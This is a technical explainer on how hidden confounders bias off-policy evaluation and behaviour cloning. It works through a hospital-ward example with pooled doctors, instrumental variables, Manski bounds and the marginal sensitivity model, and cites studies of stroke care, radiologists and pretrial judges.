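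The covariances also give the error in the estimated value of any other policy. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Fitted-Q-Evaluation and Iteration under Sequentially Exogenous Unobserved Confounders*, derive the exact bias in an average computed from confounded logs. For a single decision, it equals the action's covariance divided by the overall probability of the action. For treatment on the ward, this is 0.0375 / 0.5 = 0.075, the difference between 0.825 and 0.75. For a whole policy, the error is

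estimated value − true value = sum over actions of [ π(a | s) / b(a | s) ] × Cov( b(a | s, u), r(s, a, u) ).

The ratio in this formula is the importance weight, so a policy that favours a rare action also magnifies that action's confounding. If doctors give a drug to only 5% of patients, a covariance of 0.01 raises the drug's logged average by 0.2.

*Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning* (Gao and Yin, 2023) gives an example with the same pattern. If we reverse the signs of its risks to get rewards, treatment earns 2 for half the people and 0 for the other half, while no treatment earns 0 for the first half and 1 for the second. Human decision-makers choose the better action 80% of the time and earn 1.2 on average. In the logs, treating everyone appears to earn 1.6, but it actually earns 1. A policy cloned from the logs would earn 0.75.

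The problem also arises outside medicine. Jeunen and London simulate a service that recommends one of two items. One has an expected reward of 0.7 for every user, and the other has a reward of 1 for a niche group and 0 for everyone else. The system that produced the logs had access to each user's group and usually recommended the better item. If the groups are equally large and the system chose correctly 90% of the time, the niche item has a logged average of 0.9, because it went mostly to people who like it. If it were recommended to everyone, its average would be 0.5. In their simulations, with two million records each, the standard estimate ranked the wrong item higher unless the logging system made many mistakes, so the problem is worst when the demonstrators choose well.

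### A limit on deaths

Suppose the hospital also requires a death rate of at most 0.20. The logs contain 75 deaths among 400 patients, a rate of 0.1875, so current practice satisfies the limit. Since every importance weight for the clone is 1, its estimated death rate is also 0.1875. Its actual rate is 0.275, or 110 deaths among 400 patients. Replacing the doctors with a clone of their average behaviour would therefore cause 35 more deaths and break the limit, even though the clone's estimated death rate is within it.

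Treating everyone has an even lower estimated death rate, 0.175, but the actual rate is 0.25. No policy based on the logged state alone can meet the limit, because it can only vary the proportion of these patients it treats, and its death rate will lie between 0.25 if it treats them all and 0.30 if it treats none. The doctors stay under 0.20 only because they can see the cue.

Satija and colleagues' constraints and Galesloot and colleagues' shield also have this problem, because both rely on the same records. The constraints would use a predicted death rate of 0.1875 for the clone. As the log grew, the shield's range for the death rate under treatment would narrow around 0.175, so a threshold of 0.20 would allow treatment.

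The same applies to the driver's clone in the highway example. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) points out that the clone fails to avoid accidents because it does not respond to the tail lights.

### When demonstrators use the cue badly

The logs can also understate the clone's value. Suppose the drug works as before, but doctors on another ward misread the cue and treat patients with probability 0.25 when u = 1 and 0.75 when u = 0. These doctors make the worse choice three times out of four, and only 0.6375 of their patients survive. They still treat half of their patients, so their clone is the same as the first ward's and also achieves 0.725. Both covariances have changed sign, and the gap is −0.0875.

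| | Cue used well | Cue used badly |
|---|---|---|
| Logged survival | 0.8125 | 0.6375 |
| Clone's actual survival | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| Logged death rate | 0.1875 | 0.3625 |
| Clone's actual death rate | 0.275 | 0.275 |

On the second ward, copying the doctors without their cue would *save* 35 lives among 400 patients, but the logs would make the copy look more dangerous than it is. They would also understate the survival rate if everyone were treated, giving 0.675 instead of the actual 0.75.

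Demonstrators can perform this poorly. *Experimental Evaluation of Individualized Treatment Rules* (2019) illustrates a rule that does worse than treating the same proportion of people at random. Li and Imai add that such a rule can still have a higher overall value than a better-targeted one, for example if the treatment helps most people and the better-targeted rule treats very few. A negative gap therefore means that the demonstrators chose the wrong people to treat, but it does not show that their overall results were poor.

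An analyst cannot tell from action frequencies which ward the records came from. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, study this ambiguity in expert data that contain neither the cue nor any rewards, although their learner can see the cue once it starts acting. If such data from the ward showed that doctors treated half the patients, two opposite rules would fit. Treating only patients with u = 1 gives a survival rate of 0.9, and treating only those with u = 0 gives 0.55. Tennenholtz and colleagues conclude that choosing among rules that match the data equally well can produce a "suboptimal or even catastrophic policy". Logged outcomes add information but do not settle the direction of the bias, because the outcomes of actions the doctors did not take are still missing. An analyst who wants to assume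 that the logs overstate the clone's value has to argue, from knowledge of the ward, that the doctors use their cue well.

### A disappearing gain over stroke physicians

In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) used a South Korean national registry of stroke patients to learn policies for prescribing drugs that prevent blood clots. The learned policies appeared to outperform physicians. The study shows how differences between patients can appear in a value estimate as the benefit of a better policy. It does not demonstrate hidden confounding, because the registry recorded the confounder, which was stroke severity at admission.

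The main analysis covered 44,894 patients admitted after a change in guidelines in 2018. The reward depended mostly on disability three months after the stroke, measured on the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. Rhee estimated the policies' values with fitted Q-evaluation, which uses regression to predict the return of each action in each state. The learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the physicians (p = 0.048). When the reward also penalised early neurological deterioration, the advantage grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The gain is small, equivalent to about 6% of one point on the Rankin scale, but it looks statistically convincing.

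Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and used the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the reward. Severely and mildly ill patients who recovered as well as predicted now received the same reward. After a similar adjustment to the deterioration penalty, the advantage fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). In 35,744 patients with one-year outcomes, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat strokes for any of the treatments compared.

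The reason the gain disappeared is less certain. Rhee argues that the original reward carried information about severity, which the evaluation wrongly counted as a treatment benefit. But subtracting a prediction made at admission lowers the values of any two fixed policies by the same amount, so an exact evaluation would show the same difference before and after. The drop suggests that the regression had not fully separated severity from treatment, even though severity was among its inputs. The adjusted reward also left out separate terms for death and near-complete recovery, which may have contributed to the drop. Rhee estimates that the adjustment could have removed up to 27% of any true benefit, which is too little to explain the whole drop.

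The E-value, a common check for hidden confounding, measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. For the advantage of 0.0101 it was about 18, which would normally be reassuring. But Rhee points out that the E-value does not test for errors in handling a recorded factor.

Rhee could make the adjustment only because the registry contained baseline severity. An analyst cannot predict the outcome from a cue that nobody recorded, and so has nothing to subtract. A spurious gain of the same size would therefore remain after every reanalysis of this kind.

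## What changes when several demonstrators are pooled

So far, every doctor on the ward has treated 75% of the patients with u = 1 and 25% of those with u = 0. But a log pools the decisions of whoever was working, and doctors who differ widely in what they notice can produce exactly the same pooled records as doctors who all behave alike.

### One doctor who sees the cue and one who flips a coin

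Suppose two doctors share the ward and each patient is randomly assigned to one of them. The observant doctor acts on the cue, treating every patient with u = 1 and nobody else. The other doctor flips a coin to decide whether to treat each patient. Of 400 patients, each doctor sees 100 with u = 1 and 100 with u = 0.

| | Observant doctor | Coin-flipper | Pooled log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |
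| Survival with treatment | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 |
| Survival without treatment | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Overall survival | 0.90 | 0.725 | 0.8125 |

Every figure in the last column matches the ward's original log, so the pooled clone is the same as before. Its survival rate is 0.725, the same as the coin-flipper's. If the clone replaced both doctors, the 35 extra deaths would all be among the observant doctor's patients, where survivors would fall from 180 to 145.

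With random assignment, the gap between the informed demonstrators and the pooled clone is the average of the doctors' individual gaps, weighted by caseload. The observant doctor's gap is 0.175 and the coin-flipper's is zero, which gives the ward's 0.0875. Individual gaps can cancel out. If half the doctors used the cue well and half used it badly, as on the two wards compared earlier, together they would treat 50% of the patients with u = 1 and 50% of those with u = 0, so the pooled log would contain no hidden confounding even though every doctor used a hidden cue. Survival among their treated patients would average 0.75, the correct value for treating everyone.

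The same averaging affects Λ, the largest factor by which a hidden cue changes the odds of an action. The odds of treatment in the pooled log are 1 to 1 overall and 3 to 1 among patients with u = 1, so the pooled Λ is 3. The coin-flipper's own Λ is 1, because the cue does not affect the coin flips. The observant doctor's Λ is unbounded, because that doctor always treats when u = 1.

The pooled Λ thus depends on both how the doctors divide the patients and how they decide. If the coin-flipper saw only a tenth of the patients, the pooled Λ would be 19. Asking one doctor how much they rely on bedside impressions therefore gives little idea of the pooled Λ. A limit of 3, though correct for the whole log, would be wrong for the observant doctor's records alone.

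A promise to do no worse than "current practice" also becomes a promise to do no worse than the demonstrators' average. Treating everyone gives a survival rate of 0.75, which is slightly better than the coin-flipper's and much worse than the observant doctor's, so the hospital might gain by replacing only the coin-flipper but lose by replacing both.

### Why efficient estimators ignore who decided

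Pooling has a statistical advantage. If one doctor always treats and another never does, only their combined records cover both actions. *Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Logging Policies* (Kallus, Saito and Uehara, 2020) studies how best to combine such records when each logging policy contributes a fixed number of them.

An analyst can compute importance weights from the whole group's action probabilities, or make a separate estimate from each demonstrator's records, using that demonstrator's own probabilities, and give more weight to the more precise estimates. Which approach is more precise depends on the problem. Kallus and colleagues derive the lowest variance that a broad class of unbiased estimators can reach. An estimator that combines the group's probabilities with a model of expected reward reaches that minimum, and knowing who made each decision cannot lower it.

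The proof assumes that every demonstrator chooses actions using only the recorded state. Under that assumption, each demonstrator's records estimate the same quantity and differ only in precision. On the ward, the doctors' records estimate different quantities. For the policy of treating everyone, the observant doctor's records give 0.9, while the coin-flipper's give the correct value, 0.75. Weights based on the group's probabilities give 0.825, and weighting the two estimates by their precision gives 0.823. The difference between the doctors' estimates is evidence that something is wrong, but it can't be seen if the doctors' names are discarded.

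### Comparing doctors whose patients are assigned by chance

If the log records which doctor saw each patient, and patients were assigned to doctors at random, an analyst can test for hidden information by comparing survival among the patients each doctor treated. If neither doctor used anything beyond the logged state, each doctor's treated patients would be a random sample of the patients in that state, even if one doctor treated far more of them. The two survival rates would then differ only by chance. In the example, the rates are 0.90 and 0.75, with 100 treated patients per doctor, and a standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.005.

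Every patient in this comparison received the same treatment, so it avoids the main weakness of Alur and colleagues' swapping test, which can give a positive result simply because treatment works.

The comparison requires that the doctors affect survival only through the decision to treat. The observant doctor's *untreated* patients also have a higher survival rate, 0.90 against 0.70, but a doctor who ignored the cue and gave everyone better aftercare could produce the same pattern. The comparison can also miss a cue that both doctors use. If both treated 75% of the patients with u = 1 and 25% of those with u = 0, their records would look alike.

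### When harder cases go to particular doctors

Many workplaces deliberately send difficult cases to certain people. Suppose a triage nurse can see the cue and the doctors cannot. Patients with u = 1 are in more danger without the drug. The nurse sends three-quarters of them, and a quarter of the patients with u = 0, to a senior doctor, and the rest to a junior doctor. The senior doctor treats a random 80% of the patients they receive, and the junior doctor treats a random 20% of theirs.

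| | Senior doctor | Junior doctor | Pooled log | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival with treatment | 0.825 | 0.675 | 0.795 | 0.75 |
| Survival without treatment | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The pooled log is confounded even though neither doctor uses a hidden cue. The cue influences which doctor a patient sees, and the doctor influences whether the patient gets the drug. The doctor's identity is therefore a confounder, and a hidden one if the log does not record it.

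Recording the doctors' names solves the problem in this example. Each doctor treats at random, so each doctor's results are correct for that doctor's own patients. Each sees 200 patients, so a simple average of their rates gives the correct 0.75 and 0.70. But the test for hidden information would mislead an analyst who assumed that patients were assigned to doctors at random. Survival among treated patients differs by 15 percentage points between the two doctors, the same gap as between the observant doctor and the coin-flipper, but here it comes from the nurse's knowledge rather than either doctor's.

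Adjusting for identity fails if the doctors also respond to the cue, because each doctor's treated and untreated patients differ. It also fails if each doctor makes the same choice for every patient. If the senior doctor treated everyone and the junior doctor nobody, the pooled log would again be identical to the ward's original one. The senior doctor's records would include no untreated patients to compare with the treated ones.

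Assignment does not have to be random across the whole hospital. A rule that sends patients with low blood pressure to the senior doctor causes no problem if the log includes blood pressure and the analyst compares patients with similar readings. Problems arise when assignment depends on something the log omits, such as a nurse's impression or a patient's request for a particular doctor.

### Logs that do not name the demonstrators

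If the ward's log omits the doctors' names, an analyst cannot tell whether it came from two similar doctors, from an observant doctor and one who chose at random, or from doctors whose patients were sorted by a nurse. The missing names cause no bias if patients are assigned at random and the doctors differ only in habit, but the analyst cannot check whether this is the case. Records from one person also tend to resemble each other, so without names it is harder to judge how much independent evidence the log contains.

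Some methods compensate for the missing information by assuming that the demonstrators are equally competent. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Balazadeh, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2024) considers teachers who adapt to students' learning styles when the data include only grades and demographics. Its method uses the teachers' actions to infer how common each kind of student is, which gives a new system a better starting point for learning by trial and error.

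To make this inference, Balazadeh and colleagues assume that every expert chooses better actions more often, to the same degree, set by a known competence parameter. In their model, the observant doctor would have infinite competence and the coin-flipper none, so no single value fits both. They also suggest judging how much the unobserved factors matter by how unpredictable the experts' actions are. This works if the experts are competent, but two coin-flippers would be as unpredictable as possible without responding to anything.

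### Using the demonstrator as an instrument

Besides revealing a problem, differences between demonstrators can work a little like an experiment. Some doctors prescribe a drug more readily than their colleagues, and some judges release more defendants. If cases reach them at random, chance makes treatment more likely for some patients than for others. Economists call the demonstrator's identity an *instrument*.

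Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, set out the standard conditions. Decision-makers must differ in how often they take the action. Their identity must be unrelated to the hidden features of their cases and to how those cases would turn out. It must also affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. This last condition holds automatically in the settings they study, such as bail and lending, where the decision only determines whether anyone sees the outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. On a hospital ward it must be assumed, because doctors can affect survival in other ways.

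To see how an instrument works, suppose a liberal prescriber and a cautious one both see the cue. The liberal prescriber treats 90% of patients with u = 1 and 40% of those with u = 0, while the cautious one treats 60% and 10%, respectively. Each sees 100 patients with u = 1 and 100 with u = 0. Their pooled records are again identical to the ward's original log.

| | Liberal prescriber | Cautious prescriber | Difference |
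|---|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | 130 | 70 | 60 |
| Treated patients who survive | 105 | 60 | 45 |

The liberal prescriber treats 60 more patients and has 45 more treated survivors. Dividing 45 by 60 gives 0.75, the true survival rate if everyone were treated. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.70, the true rate if no one were treated. The instrument recovers these rates even though both doctors select patients using a hidden cue and the pooled log overstates both rates.

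The calculation gives the right value for the ward because the 60 extra patients are typical of the ward, with 30 from each group. If both doctors treated everyone with u = 1, and the liberal prescriber also treated some patients with u = 0, all the extra patients would have u = 0. The calculation would then give 0.6, which is correct for those patients but too low for the ward.

Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only under a further condition. Roughly, the influence of a decision-maker's identity on the decision must be uncorrelated, across hidden features, with the chance of a good outcome. The condition holds if all decision-makers respond to the hidden features in the same way and differ only by a fixed amount in their probability of acting, as the two prescribers do. Chen and colleagues consider it too strong for many real settings.

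The observant doctor and the coin-flipper break it completely. Both treat 100 patients, so the formula would divide by zero. Changing the coin slightly does not help:

- If the coin-flipper treated 40% of patients, the observant doctor would have 20 more treated patients and 30 more treated survivors. The estimated survival rate under treatment would be 1.5, which is impossible.
- If the coin-flipper treated 60%, the coin-flipper would have 20 more treated patients but no more treated survivors. The estimate would be zero, as if treating everyone would kill everyone.

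The true rate is 0.75 in both cases. The two doctors differ in how well they identify the patients who need the drug, but the formula attributes the whole difference in their results to how often they treat.

Most uses of this design instead assume *monotonicity*, meaning that a more liberal doctor would treat every patient whom a cautious doctor would treat. The instrument then measures the effect on compliers, the patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) points out that nobody can tell in advance which new patients are compliers, so an effect measured on them is a weak basis for a policy. The coin-flipper violates monotonicity even at a treatment rate of 40%, because some of the patients who get the drug by chance have u = 0, and the observant doctor would not treat them.

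Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) show in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation* that a valid instrument can also be used to determine a new policy's value when demonstrators make an unlimited sequence of confounded decisions. They apply their estimator to data from a short-video platform.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Differences in skill this large also occur in real hospitals. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, examined 5.5 million chest X-rays from emergency departments run by the US Veterans Health Administration. Which radiologist read an X-ray depended largely on when the patient arrived and who was available. They calculated each radiologist's diagnosis rate (the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia) and miss rate (the share sent home without a diagnosis who returned with pneumonia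 within ten days).

Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of miss rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. If all radiologists ranked patients in the same order and differed only in their threshold for diagnosis, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, the miss rate at the 90th percentile was 0.7 percentage points higher than at the 10th. Using the radiologist as an instrument in the standard way would lead to the absurd conclusion that diagnosing pneumonia, and so giving antibiotics, makes patients more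 likely to return with it.

Chan and colleagues use the same two rates to rank some radiologists by skill. A radiologist who diagnoses more patients than a colleague and still misses more cases must be less skilled. The same is true of one who diagnoses one percentage point fewer patients but misses two points more, because diagnosing one point fewer can add at most one point of misses, even if all those patients had pneumonia. If we count untreated patients who die on the ward as misses, the observant doctor's miss rate is 5% and the coin-flipper's is 15%. They treat equally often, so the rule correctly ranks the coin-flipper lower.

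These comparisons depend on how patients were assigned to radiologists. Patient characteristics that strongly predicted a missed case only weakly predicted which radiologist read the X-ray. Chan and colleagues found small differences between the patients of radiologists with high and low diagnosis rates. These differences were negligible in a subset of hospitals chosen because patients' ages were balanced, and the main results held there too. Such checks cover only recorded characteristics, but they make it less likely that certain radiologists systematically received sicker patients.

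To estimate how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the disease and diagnoses every patient whose signal exceeds a chosen threshold. The signal's correlation with the patient's condition was 0.76 for a radiologist at the 10th percentile of skill and 0.93 at the 90th. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in decisions and 78% of the variation in outcomes. These figures depend on the model, unlike the finding that radiologists who diagnose more also miss more.

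In the model, radiologists weigh a missed case almost seven times as heavily as an unnecessary diagnosis. Less skilled radiologists are less sure who is healthy, so they have good reason to diagnose more patients. Making everyone diagnose at the same rate could make results worse. A high treatment rate may therefore be a sign of poor information and not just a preference for treatment.

### Bounds that need only random assignment

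Without monotonicity or equal skill, an analyst can no longer calculate a policy's exact value, but random assignment still limits it. Consider the policy of treating everyone. The log shows what happened to the patients each doctor treated. The others might all have died under treatment, or all survived. Each doctor's records therefore give a lowest and a highest possible value:

lowest = share of patients treated who survived

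highest = share of patients treated who survived + share not treated

Here "share" means a share of all that doctor's patients. Random assignment gives every doctor the same mix of patients, so the true value must lie inside every doctor's range. The analyst can therefore keep the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. Such limits are often called Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski.

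| Records used | Lowest value of treating everyone | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Observant doctor | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Coin-flipper | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Both, compared by name | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Pooled log without names | 0.4125 | 0.9125 |

The doctors' names narrow the range from a width of 0.5 to 0.425. They also show that the observant doctor's treated patients cannot be typical of the ward, because that doctor's records, taken at face value, put the value of treating everyone at 0.9, above the upper limit of 0.875. The range still includes the pooled estimate of 0.825, which is wrong. It also includes the doctors' combined survival rate of 0.8125, so it does not show whether treating everyone would beat that rate.

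Adding a doctor who nearly always treats would narrow the range far more. If a third doctor saw a random share of patients and treated 95% of them, the range would be at most 0.05 wide, however that doctor chose the other 5%. These bounds are therefore narrowest when, for each action the new policy might take, some demonstrator takes it almost every time.

Chen and colleagues extend these bounds to any number of decision-makers and to outcomes with several categories, and prove that no narrower range follows from the same assumptions. They also train classifiers on the bounds. In one experiment, they took 10,459 home loan applications, simulated ten loan officers who could see a hidden variable, and concealed the repayment outcome whenever an officer rejected an application. Classifiers trained on the bounds were more accurate than those trained on the exact formula, even when the simulation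 satisfied the formula's extra condition. They suggest that the formula's ratio is hard to estimate, while the bounds require only ordinary averages.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) uses similar bounds to study judges' pretrial release decisions. A judge who releases someone who looks risky on paper may have learned something reassuring in court. Random assignment of defendants to judges limits how far this explanation can go, because the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges bound how badly those detained by stricter judges could have behaved.

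The test detects misrankings. Suppose the defendants a judge released from one group missed court at a higher rate than the upper bound on the rate at which detained defendants from another group would have missed it if released. If the judge cares equally about a missed court date in either group, no private information can justify those choices. In data on New York City from 2008 to 2013, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. Their decisions responded too little to the difference between predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants.

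Rambachan examines each judge separately and allows judges to differ in both private information and priorities. According to Rambachan, an earlier study that pooled the same city's judges and compared their choices with an algorithm's could draw conclusions about their decisions only by assuming that they all had the same priorities and private information. In the ward example, making that assumption would mean treating the observant doctor and the coin-flipper as equally perceptive.

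The method also works with other sources of chance variation, which is useful when a hospital assigns patients to doctors by difficulty. Rambachan mentions staffing constraints that make doctors less likely to order a heart test on some days of the week. If patients who arrive on those days are similar to those who arrive on other days, the day can serve as the instrument, even if the log omits the doctors' names.

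Random assignment alone often leaves a range too wide to support a decision, as it does for treating everyone on the ward. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) shows how analysts can also assume a limit on how much average outcomes differ between cases that decision-makers selected and similar-looking cases they did not. On the ward, this would limit how much the untreated patients' average outcome, had they been treated, could differ from that of similar-looking patients who were treated. A tighter limit gives a narrower range, but analysts cannot confirm from the log that the limit is correct.

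## Bounding a policy's value when one decision is confounded

A confounded log rules out some values for a new policy but does not determine the exact value. How many values it rules out depends on what the analyst assumes about the hidden cue.

### Bounds that assume nothing about the cue

Manski's bounds need no assumption about the cue. For the ward's pooled log, they put the value of treating everyone between 0.4125 and 0.9125, as found earlier, because the 200 untreated patients might all have died or all have survived under treatment. The same reasoning puts the value of treating no one between 0.40 and 0.90. The pooled clone treats a random half of the patients, so its range is midway between these two, from 0.406 to 0.906.

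The width of 0.5 is the share of patients whose outcome under the policy is missing, and a longer log does not reduce it. The range for treating everyone always includes the doctors' own average, here 0.8125. Its lower limit counts only the treated patients who survived, whereas the doctors' average counts all survivors. Its upper limit assumes that treatment would have saved every untreated patient, and the doctors cannot have done better than that. These bounds alone therefore cannot show whether treating everyone is better or worse than what the doctors did. Kallus and Zhou call policy choice based on such bounds highly conservative, because it ignores the log's evidence about how doctors choose treatments.

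A sensitivity model gives narrower ranges by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden cues may influence actions. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017) trace the idea to the dispute over smoking in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain why smokers get lung cancer more often. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the difference, such a predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people thought that likely, so the calculation strengthened the case against smoking without ruling out a hidden confounder.

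### Two limits on the odds of an action

The two most widely used sensitivity models for this problem both use the odds of an action, meaning the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it.

| | u = 1 | u = 0 | Logged state alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of treatment | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Odds of treatment | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Paul Rosenbaum's 1987 model assumes that if two patients have the same logged state but different hidden cues, their odds of treatment differ by a factor of at most Γ. On the ward, this factor is 3 divided by 1/3, so Γ = 9. If we pick one patient of each kind and learn that the doctors treated exactly one of them, there is a 90% chance that they treated the patient with u = 1. The model suits studies that match patients in pairs.

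Tan's *marginal sensitivity model*, from 2006, compares a patient's odds given the cue with the odds given the logged state alone:

1/Λ ≤ (odds of action a given s and u) / (odds of action a given s) ≤ Λ

As before, Λ is 3 on the ward. This model suits importance weighting, which already uses the probability of each action given the logged state.

Setting either parameter to 1 means assuming no hidden confounding, and larger values allow more. Neither model restricts how strongly the cue affects the outcome, so a cue that barely changes the doctors' choices may still separate patients who will certainly die from those who will certainly live.

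Zhao and colleagues prove how the two parameters relate. If Λ is at most 3, then Γ is at most 9, because one patient's odds can be three times the overall odds and another's a third of them. But if Γ is 9, Λ can be anything from 3 to 9. On the ward, Λ is only 3 because the two kinds of patient are equally common. If only 1% of patients had u = 1 and the doctors behaved as before towards each kind, Γ would still be 9. The overall odds of treatment, however, would be about 0.34, and the odds for that 1% would be 8.8 times as high.

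The notation in this literature is easy to misread. Kallus and Zhou use Γ for the marginal parameter and Λ for something else. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2024) and *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) also use Γ for the marginal parameter. Kallus and Zhou and Hess and colleagues treat lower outcomes as better, so the upper end of their intervals is the pessimistic one.

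### From the odds limit to a limit on each weight

Importance weighting divides by b(a | s), the probability of the action given the logged state. To get the right answer, it would have to divide by b(a | s, u), the probability given the cue as well. Each record therefore needs a correction:

w = b(a | s) / b(a | s, u)

On the ward, a treated patient with u = 1 gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.75 = 2/3, because the doctors treat such patients more often than average, so they are overrepresented in the treated group. A treated patient with u = 0 gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.25 = 2. The treated survivors are 135 patients with u = 1 and 30 with u = 0. Their weighted total is 135 × 2/3 + 30 × 2 = 150 out of 200, which gives 0.75, the true value of treating everyone.

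Without the cue, an analyst cannot calculate these weights, but the marginal sensitivity model limits them. Writing b for b(a | s), the derivation has three steps:

1. The odds of the action given the logged state are b / (1 − b). The odds given the cue therefore lie between b / (1 − b) divided by Λ and b / (1 − b) multiplied by Λ.
2. One divided by a probability equals 1 plus one divided by its odds. So 1 / b(a | s, u) lies between 1 + (1 − b) / (Λb) and 1 + Λ(1 − b) / b.
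3. Multiplying by b gives the limits on the weight: b + (1 − b) / Λ ≤ w ≤ b + Λ(1 − b).

With b = 0.5 and Λ = 3, each weight must lie between 2/3 and 2. The ward's two true weights equal these limits.

In addition to this interval, Bruns-Smith and Zhou require the weights to average 1 for each action in each logged state. The weights make the mix of patients who received the action match the mix of all patients in that state, without changing the total number who received it. On the ward, 150 treated patients have a weight of 2/3 and 50 have a weight of 2, so the average is (100 + 100) / 200 = 1.

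### The worst case

To find the lowest possible value of treating everyone, we give the largest weights to the worst outcomes. Each weight is either 2 or 2/3 and the weights must average 1, so 50 of the 200 treated patients have weight 2. These are all 35 who died and 15 of the survivors. The other 150 survivors have weight 2/3. The weighted survival rate is (15 × 2 + 150 × 2/3) / 200 = 0.65.

The same result follows from a formula that works for any kind of reward. Every record has at least the minimum weight, which contributes a multiple of the ordinary mean. The extra weight goes to the worst records, and their share is always 1 / (1 + Λ), whatever b is:

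lowest value = α × (mean reward) + (1 − α) × (mean of the worst 1 / (1 + Λ) share), where α = b + (1 − b) / Λ

For the policy of treating everyone, α is 2/3, the mean is 0.825, and the worst quarter has a survival rate of 15/50 = 0.3. The lowest value is (2/3)(0.825) + (1/3)(0.3) = 0.65. Replacing the worst quarter with the best quarter, all of whom survived, gives the highest value, (2/3)(0.825) + (1/3)(1) = 0.883. In finance, the mean of the worst share is called conditional value at risk.

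Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, derive the same bounds in a way that may be easier to judge. The treated patients' outcomes are already known, so only the untreated patients' outcomes under treatment need to be bounded. They show that if the odds are limited by Λ, any outcome under treatment would be between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among the untreated patients as among the treated ones. The treated patients had a death rate of 0.175, so with Λ = 3 the untreated patients could have had a death rate of up to 0.525 under treatment. At that upper limit, averaging the two groups gives a death rate of 0.35 and a survival rate of 0.65. The untreated patients' true death rate under treatment is 0.325.

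The range widens as Λ grows:

| Λ | Lowest value of treating everyone | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| 1.5 | 0.781 | 0.854 |
| 2 | 0.738 | 0.869 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.883 |
| 9 | 0.458 | 0.903 |
| No limit | 0.4125 | 0.9125 |

With no limit on Λ, the worst share shrinks to the worst possible outcome, and the formula gives Manski's bounds. At Λ = 1.5, the range misses the true value of 0.75 because the assumption is false on this ward. At Λ = 2, the assumption is still false, but the range happens to include the true value because the ward's cue biases the estimate less than the worst cue of that strength could.

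Confusing Γ with Λ can make the bounds too wide or too narrow. Under Rosenbaum's model with Γ = 9, the value of treating everyone is between 0.584 and 0.901. An analyst who enters that 9 in a program that expects the marginal parameter Λ will get 0.458 to 0.903, which is hardly better than assuming nothing. Entering the ward's Λ of 3 in a program for Rosenbaum's model is more dangerous, because the resulting range of 0.718 to 0.879 is narrower than the assumption justifies.

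All these ranges ignore sampling error. Zhao and colleagues account for it with a bootstrap. They resample the records many times, recompute both ends of the range each time, and report a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. In large samples, this interval contains the whole range with at least the stated confidence. For the ward's 400 records and Λ = 3, a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.54 to 0.92, and with 40,000 records, from about 0.64 to 0.89. More records can narrow the interval only as far as the range itself, 0.65 to 0.883.

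### The clone and the limit on deaths

The same calculation gives a range of 0.60 to 0.867 for treating no one. The clone treats half the patients at random, so its lowest value is (0.65 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.625 and its highest is (0.883 + 0.867) / 2 = 0.875. Its true value is 0.725, and the estimate from the log is 0.8125.

Averaging the two lowest values makes sense only if both could occur on the same ward. They could. Suppose the ward had these two kinds of patient in equal numbers:

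| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the doctors treat | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Survival with treatment | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Survival without treatment | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The log of such a ward would match the real one exactly, with 165 survivors among 200 treated patients and 160 among 200 untreated ones. The clone's survival rate would be 0.625. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) proves that, with two actions, a single hidden cue can always produce both worst cases under the marginal model. The paper notes that this is not expected to hold in general under Rosenbaum's model.

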